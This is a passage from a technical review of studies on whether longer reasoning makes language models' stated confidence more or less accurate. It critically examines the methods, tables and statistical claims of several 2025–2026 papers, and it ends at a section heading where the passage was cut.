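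Welch and colleagues found the opposite on three of their four sets of questions. With step-by-step prompting, the rejection ratio for sampled agreement rose from 0.35 to 0.68 on MathVista, though it fell on the simple task of identifying pet breeds. The results may differ partly because the studies used different conditions for "no reasoning". In Althoubi's study, Qwen3 8B wrote an average of 4,896 tokens per question on MMLU-Pro with reasoning on and 1,136 with it off. Each answer is a single letter, so the model must have written out a good deal of working in both modes, although Althoubi describes them as differing only in whether the model writes a chain of reasoning. Althoubi therefore compared long reasoning with shorter reasoning, whereas Fu and colleagues compared reasoning with answering in a single letter.

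In the same experiment, Althoubi fitted a formula that predicts whether an answer is right from six signals, including agreement, length and answer probability. For the 8B model, answer probability had a positive weight with reasoning off (0.13) and a negative one with reasoning on (−0.18). These weights don't establish Althoubi's conclusion that a higher answer probability predicts a wrong answer once the model reasons. Each weight describes what a signal adds once the other five are known, so answer probability could still be positively related to correctness by itself. Althoubi also reports no margins of error for the weights, and for the 32B model the weight was negative both with reasoning off (−0.08) and with it on (−0.38).

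## Does more thinking time make models more overconfident?

Fu et al. and Althoubi compared models with reasoning switched on and off. Users more often choose how much reasoning to use than whether to use it, because many reasoning models have a setting for effort or a token budget. Four studies from 2025 and 2026 varied that setting or asked for longer reasoning in the prompt, and all four judged confidence by what the models wrote.

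### Three levels of effort

In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested four reasoning models (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini) on five sets of questions. The sets were ARC-Challenge, which covers school science; five of the harder subjects from MMLU, including abstract algebra and international law; StrategyQA; GPQA; and SimpleQA, the only set without answer options. The models stated their confidence from 0 to 100 under four prompts similar to those Xiong and colleagues had tried on GPT-3.5.

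All four models were overconfident, and most of their confidence figures were above 85%. The overconfidence hardly showed on ARC-Challenge and MMLU, where every model got more than 90% right. On SimpleQA, no model got even 40% right, and expected calibration error (ECE) was far higher. SimpleQA's makers kept a question only if GPT-4 had got it wrong at least once, so a set of ordinary factual questions would probably show less overconfidence.

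Mei and colleagues also correlated each model's accuracy with its ECE across the five sets. The correlation was −1 for Gemini, close to −1 for DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, and −0.69 for Claude. They took a strong correlation to mean that confidence does not follow difficulty. But a correlation measures how closely the points fit a line, not how steep the line is. Suppose two models each get 90%, 60% and 30% right on three sets. If the first always states 95% confidence, its ECE is at least 0.05, 0.35 and 0.65. If the second states 95%, 80% and 65%, its ECE can be as low as 0.05, 0.20 and 0.35. Only the second model adjusts to difficulty, yet with these ECE values both correlations are −1. Claude's weaker correlation is also weak evidence that it judges difficulty better, because there are only five points per model.

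The prompt made little difference, probably because these models reason whether or not they are prompted to. The main exception was Top-K, which asks for several guesses with a confidence for each. It lowered the calibration error of o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini without much change in accuracy, but made Claude less accurate and less well calibrated. In 2023, Top-K had lowered GPT-3.5's confidence.

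The test of reasoning depth used only Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, because the other two models gave too little control over the thinking budget. OpenAI's interface offers low, medium and high effort for o3-mini. For Claude, the researchers estimated how many thinking tokens each level corresponded to and set those as limits. They averaged the two models' results. Unlike Yoon and colleagues, who also forced models to keep thinking, they let the models stop early.

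According to the abstract, reasoning models "become even more overconfident with deeper reasoning", but according to the results section, deeper reasoning improved both accuracy and calibration on average. Both statements describe the same experiment, and the details for each set of questions show how it could support both.

On GPQA, going from low to high effort raised accuracy by 10.8% and lowered ECE by 5.5%. On StrategyQA, neither changed much. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose slightly and ECE rose by much more. If the GPQA figures are percentage points and the models were overconfident in every band, their average confidence on GPQA rose by about five points, half as much as their accuracy. On SimpleQA, confidence must have risen more than accuracy. So the models seem to have become more confident with more effort on both sets, but accuracy rose enough to justify the added confidence only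 on GPQA. A model can work out the answer to a chemistry problem, but it has to recall who won a particular engineering award in 2010, which is the kind of thing SimpleQA asks.

The abstract's claim rests partly on a different result. With more effort, a larger share of answers had confidence between 85% and 100%, and the answers in some of those bands, such as 90% to 95%, were less often right. Accuracy within a band can fall without any answer getting worse. Suppose a model gives 50 answers at 92% confidence, of which 45 are right, and 50 at 78%, of which 30 are right. With more thinking, it gives the same answers but raises its confidence to 92% on 25 of the second group, of which 15 are right. The upper band now has 60 right answers out of 75, so its accuracy has dropped from 90% to 80%. This ten-point drop exaggerates the change, because the model's average overconfidence has risen by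 only 3.5 points.

Better evidence comes from the questions a model got wrong at all three effort levels. Accuracy on these is zero, so ECE equals the average stated confidence. This average rose by 7 points for o3-mini between low and high effort, and by 2 points for Claude, whose overconfidence Mei and colleagues describe as relatively constant. They put this analysis in the main text of their 2025 preprint but moved it to an appendix in the published version. In the preprint's abstract, they also wrote that confidence was often above 85% "particularly for incorrect responses", a phrase they left out of the published abstract.

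Choosing these questions leaves out every mistake that deeper reasoning corrected, so the analysis shows a drawback of extra thinking without its main benefit. It also lacks a comparison with questions that the models got right every time. If o3-mini's confidence also rose by 7 points on those, it would separate right answers from wrong ones as well as before. Mei and colleagues measured calibration but not this separation, so their results don't show whether it changed. On SimpleQA, a model may also have given a different wrong answer at each level, in which case the higher confidence applies to a new answer.

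Mei and colleagues suggest that on hard problems the model's token probabilities concentrate on the most likely path, which raises confidence without raising accuracy. They could not test this because they had no access to token probabilities. They also compare the result to a psychology experiment in which people given more time to think became more confident, even if they kept the same answer.

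With more effort, the models more often failed to give their answer in the required format, especially on GPQA, where the reasoning is full of equations. All these comparisons may therefore cover slightly different sets of answers at the three effort levels.

### A second copy that reviews the reasoning

Models can also use more thinking to check an answer. Mei and colleagues tested this by giving the reasoning and answer from one session to a new session of the same model, which rated its confidence in the answer but could not change it. They tried a neutral prompt, one that told the model to identify flaws, and one that did the same but hid the original confidence figure. They left out Gemini and used the three harder datasets (StrategyQA, GPQA and SimpleQA).

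In one case, the model was asked when the artist Jasper Johns commissioned a "splash piece" from Richard Serra. The right answer was 1969, but the model guessed 1961 from rough biographical dates and gave 75% confidence. The reviewing copy lowered the figure to 20% because the reasoning depended on guesses.

Averaged over the three models, the neutral review slightly raised expected calibration error (ECE). Both flaw-finding prompts lowered it, most of all on SimpleQA, except that hiding the original confidence slightly raised it on StrategyQA. The improvements came from o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. Claude became more overconfident, particularly on StrategyQA and SimpleQA, and the share of its confidence ratings between 90% and 95% nearly doubled.

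A GPQA chemistry question about the products of two reactions shows how a review can fail. The right answer is D. Claude chose A with 90% confidence, arguing that the product's name should contain "hexahydro" because the starting material's name did, an argument that rules out D. All three reviewing copies repeated and approved this argument and raised the confidence to 95%, even though two had been told to look for flaws. o3-mini chose C with 95% confidence. It kept that figure in the neutral review and lowered it to 75% and 80% in the two flaw-finding reviews, where it noted only a lack of detail and missed the actual mistake.

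Lower confidence doesn't necessarily mean that the reviewer found the error. Asking for flaws may reduce confidence in every answer, which helps on SimpleQA, where most answers are wrong, and can hurt on an easier set such as StrategyQA. When Kaddour and colleagues told GPT-5.2-Codex to look for bugs, its confidence fell about equally for good and bad code. To tell the two effects apart, Mei and colleagues would have needed to compare the drop for right answers with the drop for wrong ones.

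The reviewers were not always given the original reasoning. Models with a hidden chain of thought were prompted to include a written account of their reasoning in the reply, which can be much shorter and tidier than the reasoning that produced the answer. Such differences may help explain why the review worked for some models and not for Claude, but Mei and colleagues suggest only that something in Claude's undisclosed design may be responsible.

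### Predicting how confident experts are

The strongest claim against longer reasoning comes from a workshop paper, *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025), which concluded that larger reasoning budgets consistently made calibration worse. However, the paper uses "confidence" in a different sense from the other studies.

Lacombe and colleagues' main test uses reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose writers mark many statements with low, medium, high or very high confidence, based on how much evidence there is and how far scientists agree on it. The researchers removed the marks from 300 statements and asked models to predict them. They ran a similar test on 1,053 substances and exposures that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had sorted by the strength of the evidence that they cause cancer.

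Lacombe and colleagues turned the labels into scores from 0 for "low" to 3 for "very high" and called a model overconfident if its average score was above the experts'. This measures bias in judging scientific evidence, not a gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, because the model never reports how sure it is of its own prediction. A model that labels a statement "high" when the IPCC said "medium" has overrated the evidence for a claim about the climate, but it may have been unsure of that label. A model could also be certain that a statement deserves the label "low", and be wrong, without counting as overconfident on this test. The bias could still matter a good deal to someone who asks a chatbot about climate science.

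The groups on the cancer scale correspond less well to levels of confidence. The five groups are "carcinogenic", "probably carcinogenic", "possibly carcinogenic", "not classifiable" and "probably not carcinogenic". "Not classifiable" means that the evidence is inadequate, whereas "probably not carcinogenic" requires some evidence of safety, so a move from one to the other is not simply a step down in confidence.

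Lacombe and colleagues tested the effect of thinking time on one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with thinking budgets from zero to its maximum of 24,576 tokens. The table shows its accuracy on the climate statements. Their graphs show 95% bootstrap intervals but don't list the values, so the last column gives approximate ranges calculated from the sample of 300.

| Thinking budget (tokens) | Correct labels | Approximate 95% range |
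|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41.7% | 36% to 47% |
| 64 to 192 (best result) | 45.0% | 39% to 51% |
| 768 (worst result) | 35.7% | 30% to 41% |
| 24,576 | 41.7% | 36% to 47% |

The early gain of about three points is well within the margin of error. The later fall is larger, but the error ranges still overlap. Because the statements were the same at every budget, comparing the model's answers directly could be more precise than these ranges suggest. Accuracy began to recover above 8,192 tokens and ended where it had started. On the cancer data, accuracy fell from 66.9% without reasoning to 62.4% with it, and was 62.2% with the maximum budget.

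The model's overrating of the evidence grew more clearly. On the climate statements, it rose from 6% without reasoning to 21.3% with a budget of 384 tokens, apparently measured against the experts' average score. On the cancer data, it rose from 15.6% to 35.6% at 320 tokens. These results support the claim that a little reasoning made Gemini 2.5 Flash rate evidence more highly, but they are weak support for a warning about thinking too long, because both budgets are less than 2% of the maximum. A few hundred tokens may not have been enough for the model to finish its reasoning, which would fit with the recovery at larger budgets.

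Comparisons between models don't suggest that reasoning makes this bias worse in general. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model, had the highest accuracy without web search (48.7%) and overrated the statements by only 0.07 on the four-level scale. GPT-4o, which does not reason at length, overrated them by 0.28, and Llama 3 70B by 0.44. OpenAI's o3 is hard to compare because it did not judge the statements one by one. After receiving all 300 in a file, it wrote a short program that picked labels based on words such as "suggest" and "unlikely" and got 40.7% right.

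With web search, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy jumped to 89.3%. Lacombe and colleagues take this as evidence that models need better information more than longer reasoning. But the IPCC reports are online and give the confidence label in brackets at the end of each statement, so the model may often have found the label itself rather than evidence for judging the statement.

### Trap questions and the idea of lock-in

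Hiremath and Hiremath (2026) later tested directly, in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, whether stated confidence gets worse as reasoning gets longer. They wrote 47 questions that invite a particular mistake. One asks how many days a frog needs to get up a ten-metre wall if it climbs three metres each day and slips back two each night. Many people say ten, but the frog reaches the top on the eighth day, before it can slip. Another asks whether all C are A if all A are B and all B are C.

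The researchers varied the amount of reasoning through the prompt, which asked for anything from a direct answer to a complete solution with several approaches and a check. They then asked the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 1. They ran each question three times, making 1,368 calls in total, and got 574 usable responses to the trap questions. The others include replies in which the model hedged, declined to answer or gave its confidence in words. Models may do these things most often when they are unsure, so the usable responses probably make them look more confident than they were.

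Only Llama 3.1 8B went through all four levels. The table gives its results, with the average confidence calculated from the other columns.

| Reasoning requested | Accuracy | Average confidence | Overconfidence (points) | Reported ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 95% | 49 | 0.044 |
| Light | 73% | 98% | 25 | 0.104 |
| Medium | 65% | 99% | 34 | 0.050 |
| Heavy | 74% | 98% | 25 | 0.015 |

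Heavy reasoning halved overconfidence, measured as confidence minus accuracy, although the paper's full title says that chain-of-thought budgets "induce overconfidence". Confidence started near its limit and rose by three points, while accuracy rose by 28. The best support for the title is the step from light to medium reasoning, where accuracy dropped by eight points and confidence did not.

Hiremath and Hiremath base their main conclusion on the last column, where calibration is worst with light reasoning. These values can't be right if they describe the same responses as the rest of the table. ECE can't be smaller than the overall gap, so an ECE of 0.044 is impossible with a gap of 0.493. Even taken at face value, the reported calibration error rises and then falls, the reverse of what the paper's theory predicts.

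The theory itself is worth setting out, because it gives a definite reason to expect harm from longer reasoning. Hiremath and Hiremath suppose that a model commits to a hypothesis early on and that everything it writes afterwards tends to support it. The longer the reasoning, the more consistent support the model has in front of it when it comes to state its confidence. If the first hypothesis is wrong on a share ε of questions, the overconfidence with a budget *B* is

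$$\text{gap}(B) = (1 - \varepsilon)\,g_{\text{right}}(B) + \varepsilon\,g_{\text{wrong}}(B)$$

where the two *g* terms are the gaps on questions with a right and a wrong first hypothesis. The model never gets the second group right, so its gap there equals its confidence. The theory takes the first gap to be close to zero. If confidence grows with *B*, the total gap must grow too.

The conclusion follows only if the model never revises a hypothesis, as the theory assumes. Some models do settle on an answer early, as Gemma 4 often did in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*. But Llama's accuracy on the trap questions rose from 46% to 74%, so it must have avoided or corrected many of its initial mistakes. Hiremath and Hiremath acknowledge that real models can revise a hypothesis. They also list 11 wrong answers given with 100% confidence, ten of which come from the condition without reasoning.

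The study tested the larger Llama 3.3 70B only with direct answers. The model got 82.5% right and was overconfident by about 16 points. The study acknowledges that it therefore doesn't show how reasoning affects the larger model, and it calls its results for the smaller one preliminary.

One proposed rule would stop a model from reasoning once its stated confidence exceeds an estimate of its accuracy by, say, ten points. The estimate could come from agreement among several continuations. The rule's proposers have not tested it, and they point out that it would fail when the continuations agree on the same wrong answer. In Althoubi's experiment, reasoning made that kind of agreement more common.

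### Ranges for numerical estimates

Asking a model for a range tests its overprecision more directly than asking how confident it is in a single answer. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) tested nine reasoning models this way at up to three levels of effort, along with two models that don't reason at length. Their 400 questions asked for statistics about personality, health and jobs, such as the percentage of Germans who score extremely high in conscientiousness. The researchers calculated the true values from survey and other data, choosing figures that had not been published in that form. For each question, the model gave an estimate and a 95% interval.

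If the models were well calibrated, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. The actual share was between 9% and 44%, depending on the model and the level of effort. Larger models did better. Claude Opus 4.5's intervals contained the true value 42.6% of the time, compared with 9.5% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The two models without long reasoning were about as overconfident as the rest, so reasoning can't be the main cause.

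The wording of the questions may explain some of the overconfidence. The example in the paper asks for a percentage and "a 95% confidence interval". In statistics, that phrase usually refers to the sampling error of a survey, which is small when hundreds of people have answered. A model that interpreted it this way would give a narrow interval even if its estimate was little better than a guess. People can make the same mistake. It would have been clearer to ask for a range that the model is 95% sure contains the true figure.

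Hobor and colleagues corrected the intervals with a method called conformal prediction. They took 30% of a model's answers and divided the error of each estimate by the width of its interval. They then found the value *q* that about 95% of these ratios did not exceed, and applied it to the other answers. If the original interval runs from *l* to *u* around an estimate *ŷ*, the new one is

$$\left[\,\hat{y} - q\,(u - l),\;\; \hat{y} + q\,(u - l)\,\right]$$

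In most cases, close to 95% of the new intervals contained the true value. The typical *q* was between 2 and 5, and the paper concludes that the intervals had to be two to five times as wide. But its formula makes them four to ten times as wide, because each new interval extends *q* times the old interval's full width on each side of the estimate. For example, if a model estimates 12% with a range from 11% to 13% and *q* is 2, the new range is 8% to 16%.

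The researchers also gave four of the models web search on a smaller set of questions. Search had nearly solved the climate task, but here it made estimates worse about 60% of the time. The models could not look up these statistics in the required form, which fits the suspicion that Gemini had found the IPCC's labels online.

More reasoning effort made the intervals wider relative to the estimates, so the models expressed less certainty. When the researchers pooled the models, the share of intervals that contained the true value did not change significantly, and the size of the errors showed no significant trend. Hobor and colleagues conclude that extra effort brings no consistent benefit, but their results vary more between models than this conclusion suggests. The next table gives the median error of the estimates as a percentage of the true value and the share of questions without a usable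 answer.

| Model | Error, low effort | Error, medium | Error, high | No usable answer, low → high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 71% | 39% | 37% | 17% → 13% |
| GPT-5 mini | 77% | 69% | 64% | 34% → 22% |
| GPT-5 nano | 89% | 83% | 78% | 23% → 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24% | 23% | 23% | 2% → 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 89% | 82% | 12% → 10% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90% | 93% | 91% | 25% → 25% |
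| Gemini 3 Pro | 16% | not tested | 21% | 22% → 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24% | 24% | 24% | 2% → 9% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 6% | 26% | 24% | 89% → 0% |

All three OpenAI models became more accurate with each increase in effort, and GPT-5.2's error fell by almost half between low and medium effort. The Claude models and Gemini 3 Flash hardly benefited. DeepSeek-Reasoner and Gemini 3 Pro seem to get worse, but their figures at low effort cover fewer questions. With a budget of 2,000 tokens, DeepSeek-Reasoner usually used all of them on reasoning and returned no answer. Its 6% error covers only about 45 of 400 questions, probably the easier ones. Gemini 3 Pro left about a fifth of the questions unanswered at low effort and none at high effort.

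These gaps also distort the pooled tests. At low effort, the models skipped some questions that they attempted at higher effort. If those questions were harder than average, skipping them made low effort look better than it was. A fair test would compare each model only on questions it answered at every effort level. Until someone runs that test, the flat average is weak evidence that extra reasoning doesn't help, and the wider intervals are some evidence that it doesn't always make models more certain.

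## Studies in which reasoning makes stated confidence more accurate

Yoon and colleagues compared six reasoning models with ordinary chat models from the same families, all with about 32 billion parameters. They report that the reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of 36 comparisons. The prompt told the chat models to reason before answering too, so the study compares a fairly direct explanation with a long chain full of checks and second thoughts. Fu and colleagues instead compared reasoning with a bare answer.

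### Six reasoning models and their counterparts

Three of the reasoning models (R1-Distill-Qwen, OR1-Preview and QwQ) had the same counterpart, Qwen2.5-Instruct. The other pairs were GLM-Z1 and GLM-4, EXAONE-Deep and EXAONE-3.5-Instruct, and the thinking and non-thinking modes of Qwen3. Each model answered 1,000 questions from each of six sets. Two sets, TriviaQA and NonambigQA, were trivia. The other four were the mathematics and non-mathematics questions from SuperGPQA and MMLU-Pro, two hard multiple-choice exams.

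Following the prompt, the model reasoned to an answer, assessed its confidence in it, and then picked one of ten confidence bands. The top band, "Almost certain", covers 90% to 100% and counts as 95%, so no answer could have a recorded confidence above 95%.

R1-Distill-Qwen, OR1-Preview and GLM-Z1 usually skipped the second step, so the researchers let them finish reasoning, then added a sentence that began "Okay, now let's assess my overall thinking process" and had them continue from there. This gave the three models an extra round of writing that the chat models did not get. Giving the chat models a second turn too hardly changed their calibration, except that GLM-4's got worse, so the extra round doesn't explain the reasoning models' advantage.

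The trivia questions matter most for interpreting the result. Reasoning seldom improves accuracy on them, because they test whether a model has learned a fact. Higher accuracy, the main reason for GPT-3.5's improvement in 2023, therefore can't explain much here. If accuracy stays about the same and expected calibration error (ECE) falls, the stated confidence must have changed. The table gives the results for three pairs, with the chat model first.

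| Questions | Models | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy plus ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Qwen2.5-Instruct → R1-Distill-Qwen | 71.8% → 72.7% | 0.129 → 0.042 | 0.769 → 0.782 | 84.7% → 76.9% |
| TriviaQA | GLM-4 → GLM-Z1 | 81.4% → 82.4% | 0.084 → 0.029 | 0.675 → 0.777 | 89.8% → 85.3% |
| TriviaQA | EXAONE-3.5 → EXAONE-Deep | 71.5% → 68.7% | 0.130 → 0.104 | 0.749 → 0.763 | 84.5% → 79.1% |
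| NonambigQA | Qwen2.5-Instruct → R1-Distill-Qwen | 51.7% → 49.1% | 0.297 → 0.195 | 0.720 → 0.749 | 81.4% → 68.6% |
| NonambigQA | GLM-4 → GLM-Z1 | 64.0% → 57.0% | 0.246 → 0.209 | 0.643 → 0.721 | 88.6% → 77.9% |
| NonambigQA | EXAONE-3.5 → EXAONE-Deep | 51.1% → 45.2% | 0.302 → 0.288 | 0.721 → 0.743 | 81.3% → 74.0% |

The last column, which is not in the paper, again gives an upper limit on average confidence. This limit fell in all six rows, by between 4.5 and 12.8 points. In four rows, the reasoning model got fewer questions right than the chat model but still had a lower ECE. So these reasoning models seem to have been better calibrated because they stated lower confidence, not because they answered more questions correctly.

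Qwen2.5-Instruct put more than 80% of its TriviaQA answers in the top two confidence bands. R1-Distill-Qwen spread its answers more widely, and when its stated confidence was above 60%, it closely matched the model's accuracy. But the model rarely stated confidence below 55%, so its confidence was well above its accuracy on the harder NonambigQA questions.

The preprint gives QwQ and Qwen3's thinking mode identical figures on all six sets. At least one of the two rows is probably a copying error, so the table leaves both out. Leaving them out removes the only pair in which the same model answers in both modes; the other pairs also differ in training. However, the preprint also tested Qwen3 in both modes in a side experiment, where the models chose only a phrase such as "Highly likely", without seeing its percentage range. Switching on thinking mode lowered ECE from 0.169 to 0.079 on TriviaQA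 and from 0.370 to 0.246 on NonambigQA. Accuracy on NonambigQA was almost the same in both modes, at 51.0% and 51.6%.

### How firm the result is

The exact figure of 33 out of 36 is open to question, although the direction of the result is clear. The figure includes the two identical rows, which supply 12 of the comparisons, and it depends on which measures are counted. For the exam questions, the paper's main table has only the Brier score and AUROC. The appendix also gives ECE, on which R1-Distill-Qwen did worse than its counterpart in MMLU-Pro mathematics (0.105 versus 0.094), a fourth exception that the count leaves out.

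Yoon and colleagues acknowledge three exceptions, in which the chat model had the higher AUROC. When a chat model's own answer was among the options, it tended to give a confidence of 95%. When the answer was missing, the model chose the nearest option and gave 85%. Yoon and colleagues argue that the chat models' advantage is unearned because using only two confidence levels inflates AUROC.

That argument doesn't hold in general, because using fewer confidence levels doesn't in itself raise AUROC. If a researcher merges two neighboring levels, every pair with a right answer at one level and a wrong answer at the other becomes a tie, which counts half. AUROC goes up only if the wrong answer had the higher confidence in most of those pairs. On a multiple-choice question, an answer that doesn't match any option is probably wrong, and a chat model that lowers its confidence for that reason gives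 the user real information, though open questions offer no such clue.

How a model expresses its confidence matters more than the paper suggests. When the models wrote a plain probability instead of choosing a band, R1-Distill-Qwen's ECE on TriviaQA was 0.184, more than four times its ECE with bands and close to Qwen2.5-Instruct's 0.195. On NonambigQA, three of the four reasoning models had no advantage in ECE with plain probabilities, and GLM-Z1 was clearly worse than GLM-4 (0.306 versus 0.217). The reasoning models' advantage in AUROC was more robust, appearing in all eight trivia comparisons with plain probabilities and in all eight with phrases alone. *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models* (2025) also found that training a model to reason improved the AUROC of its stated confidence.

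For R1-Distill-Qwen and Qwen2.5-Instruct, the evidence of improvement is stronger for ECE than for AUROC. The main tests always took the model's most likely next token. With some randomness in token selection, as R1-Distill-Qwen's developers recommend, its AUROC on TriviaQA was 0.767, no better than Qwen2.5-Instruct's 0.769, but its ECE was still much lower (0.070 versus 0.129).

Changing the prompt did not close the gap for the chat models. Top-K prompting, which lowered GPT-3.5's calibration error in 2023, raised ECE for all four chat models on both trivia sets. Multi-Step prompting lowered ECE in seven of the eight cases. With it, EXAONE-3.5 had a lower ECE on NonambigQA than the reasoning model EXAONE-Deep (0.269 versus 0.288), although the paper says that reasoning models consistently did better.

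A model whose stated confidence is more accurate when it has to answer may still fail to decline questions it can't answer correctly. Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025) found that training for reasoning can make stated confidence more accurate on reasoning tasks, but that reasoning models said "I don't know" less often on factual questions.

### Confidence along the chain of thought

Yoon and colleagues think the improvement comes from what they call slow thinking: considering alternatives, checking and backtracking. In one example, they asked R1-Distill-Qwen to name the Athenian reformer who set up the council of 500, then stopped it at each token and had it answer immediately. It always correctly answered Cleisthenes, but its confidence rose when it recalled that he had created the council, fell when it brought up Pericles, and rose again when it rejected Pericles.

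The researchers cut each chain of thought on the trivia questions at 11 points, from 0% to 100% of its length, and collected an answer and a confidence rating at each. As more of the chain was included, the reasoning models' calibration improved steadily on nearly every measure, while their accuracy changed little. The only exception was the expected calibration error (ECE) of Qwen3's thinking mode, which showed no clear trend.

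The chat models showed no such gain. Most of their trends were not statistically significant, and some of the significant ones pointed toward worse calibration. On NonambigQA, the chat models in the paper's graph had their best Brier scores before they had written any reasoning and worse scores by the end, so short reasoning sometimes made confidence less accurate on these questions.

The reasoning models' steady gain over the chain of thought may come partly from a poor start, because they were trained to think before answering, not to answer with the thinking cut off. Without any reasoning, R1-Distill-Qwen had an AUROC of 0.689 on TriviaQA, well below the 0.769 that Qwen2.5-Instruct reached with ordinary reasoning, so some of its later gain only made up that deficit.

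In the most informative follow-up, GPT-4.1 rewrote R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning in different ways, and R1-Distill-Qwen then used the edited text to give its answer and confidence again. The table shows the results on TriviaQA.

| Reasoning before the answer | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy plus ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.7% | 0.042 | 0.782 | 76.9% |
| Without the forced assessment of confidence | 72.2% | 0.063 | 0.763 | 78.5% |
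| Without phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" | 72.6% | 0.109 | 0.837 | 83.5% |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 73.1% | 0.161 | 0.734 | 89.2% |
| None | 69.7% | 0.150 | 0.689 | 84.7% |

Removing the forced assessment, which only required cutting the text short, made little difference, so thinking about the question seems to have mattered more than thinking about confidence. Removing the alternatives and backtracking hurt calibration most. It raised expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.042 to 0.161, slightly higher than with no reasoning, but did not change accuracy.

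The last column suggests that a chain with only the support for the final answer made the model four or five points more confident than no chain, while the full chain made it about eight points less confident. The paper doesn't discuss this pattern, which also appears on NonambigQA, where the sums are 84% for the one-sided chain, 82% for no chain and 69% for the full chain. If the sums are close to the real averages, reasoning can raise or lower stated confidence, depending on whether it includes anything that counts against the answer. A one-sided chain would then affect stated confidence much as reasoning affected answer probability in Fu and colleagues' study.

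In this test, GPT-4.1 kept only what supported the answer, so its edits probably removed doubts and hedges along with the alternatives, and they also shortened the text. A model that reads a one-sided argument as its own will naturally rate the answer highly. The experiment shows that stated confidence depends heavily on what the chain of thought contains, but it is weaker evidence about how the model came to write those doubts.

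Removing the hedging phrases made the model more overconfident but also better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with AUROC rising from 0.782 to 0.837. It now gave almost every answer either 95% or 65%, and most answers at 95% were right while most at 65% were wrong. Yoon and colleagues again attribute this to the use of two levels, but that explanation fails for the reason given above. A simpler reading is that phrases like "I think" lower the model's confidence in right and wrong answers alike, which reduces overconfidence but makes right answers harder to tell from wrong ones.

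### Teaching chat models to think slowly

If the style of reasoning makes stated confidence more accurate, chat models should benefit from copying it. When three chat models were given three examples of R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning on other TriviaQA questions, ECE, Brier score and AUROC all improved on both trivia sets compared with using no examples. GLM-4 improved the most, with its ECE on TriviaQA falling from 0.150 to 0.029.

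This result looks stronger than it is because the baseline is the two-turn version of the prompt, which had made GLM-4 worse. With the original one-turn prompt, GLM-4's ECE was already 0.084. Compared with the original prompt, all three models still improved in ECE on both sets, but Qwen2.5-Instruct's AUROC on NonambigQA fell from 0.720 to 0.696.

This test shows that a model can become better calibrated without any further training. Yoon and colleagues go further in the published abstract, writing that it succeeds in "fully isolating slow thinking as the source of the calibration gains". That claim is too strong because they report no control in which the examples show ordinary, direct reasoning, so some of the gain could come simply from having examples.

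They also tried to make reasoning models think for longer by adding "Wait," to the end of a finished chain of thought and having the model continue, but this did not reliably improve calibration. They conclude that the quality of the thinking matters more than its quantity, which is compatible with the mixed results that Mei and colleagues and Lacombe and colleagues got from larger thinking budgets. The advantage of reasoning models over chat models, measured by the Brier score on NonambigQA, grew with model size.

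### Confidence before and after reasoning

Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, asked where a model's stated confidence comes from. The model may have an internal sense of how likely it is to be right and be able to report it directly, or it may find out how unsure it is only by writing out possible answers. The model they tested, which they call DeepSeek R1-32B, is much smaller than DeepSeek-R1 itself. It is the same R1-Distill-Qwen that Yoon and colleagues used, so the two studies are less independent than they look.

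The researchers gave the model 270 open questions. About half were mathematics problems, and most of the rest were factual questions. They controlled the length of the model's reasoning by cutting it off when the token budget ran out, or by adding "Wait," if the model stopped too soon. The budgets ranged from zero to about 3,500 tokens.

For comparison, they used semantic entropy, a form of sampled agreement. The model answers each question ten times without reasoning, and GPT-4o mini groups the answers that mean the same thing. If a share *p*ₖ of the answers falls in group *k*, the entropy is

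$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

Higher entropy means the model is less certain. Ten identical answers give an entropy of 0, seven answers of Cambridge and three of London give 0.88, and an even split between the two gives 1.

| Questions and method | Average tokens | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts, stated confidence, no reasoning | 16 | 51% | 0.66 |
| Facts, stated confidence, 200 tokens of reasoning | 223 | 53% | 0.84 |
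| Facts, semantic entropy | 177 | 47% | 0.89 |
| Mathematics, stated confidence, no reasoning | 15 | 27% | 0.59 |
| Mathematics, stated confidence, 200 tokens of reasoning | 222 | 56% | 0.73 |
| Mathematics, semantic entropy | 241 | 25% | 0.86 |

Across all 270 questions, stated confidence without reasoning had an AUROC of 0.56, barely better than guessing and lower than for either type of question alone. The model was probably more confident in its answers to the mathematics problems than to the factual questions, although it got far fewer of the mathematics problems right.

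The result on factual questions is the easiest to interpret, because a couple of hundred tokens of reasoning raised AUROC from 0.66 to 0.84 while hardly changing how many the model got right. On mathematics, reasoning also doubled accuracy, so the AUROC figures with and without reasoning cover quite different sets of mistakes. The comparison with semantic entropy has the same problem, because semantic entropy rates the answers the model gives without reasoning.

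AUROC measures neither calibration nor overconfidence, although Podolak and Verma describe their results in both terms. The few confidence levels they report show that the model remained very overconfident. With up to 500 tokens of reasoning, it got 63% of the questions right, while its average confidence stayed at about 95% for right answers and fell to about 80% for wrong ones. That implies an overall average confidence of about 89%, which is 26 points above its accuracy. Reasoning made the model's stated confidence much more useful for spotting errors, but did not make it a reliable estimate of the chance that an answer was right.

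Podolak and Verma found that more forced reasoning helped, which seems to conflict with Yoon and colleagues' failure to improve calibration by adding "Wait,". But Yoon and colleagues lengthened chains that were already complete, whereas much of Podolak and Verma's gain came in the first few hundred tokens, when the alternative was to stop the model early or not let it think at all. Podolak and Verma also measured ranking, while Yoon and colleagues' test used the Brier score.

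### Whether the model knows before it reasons

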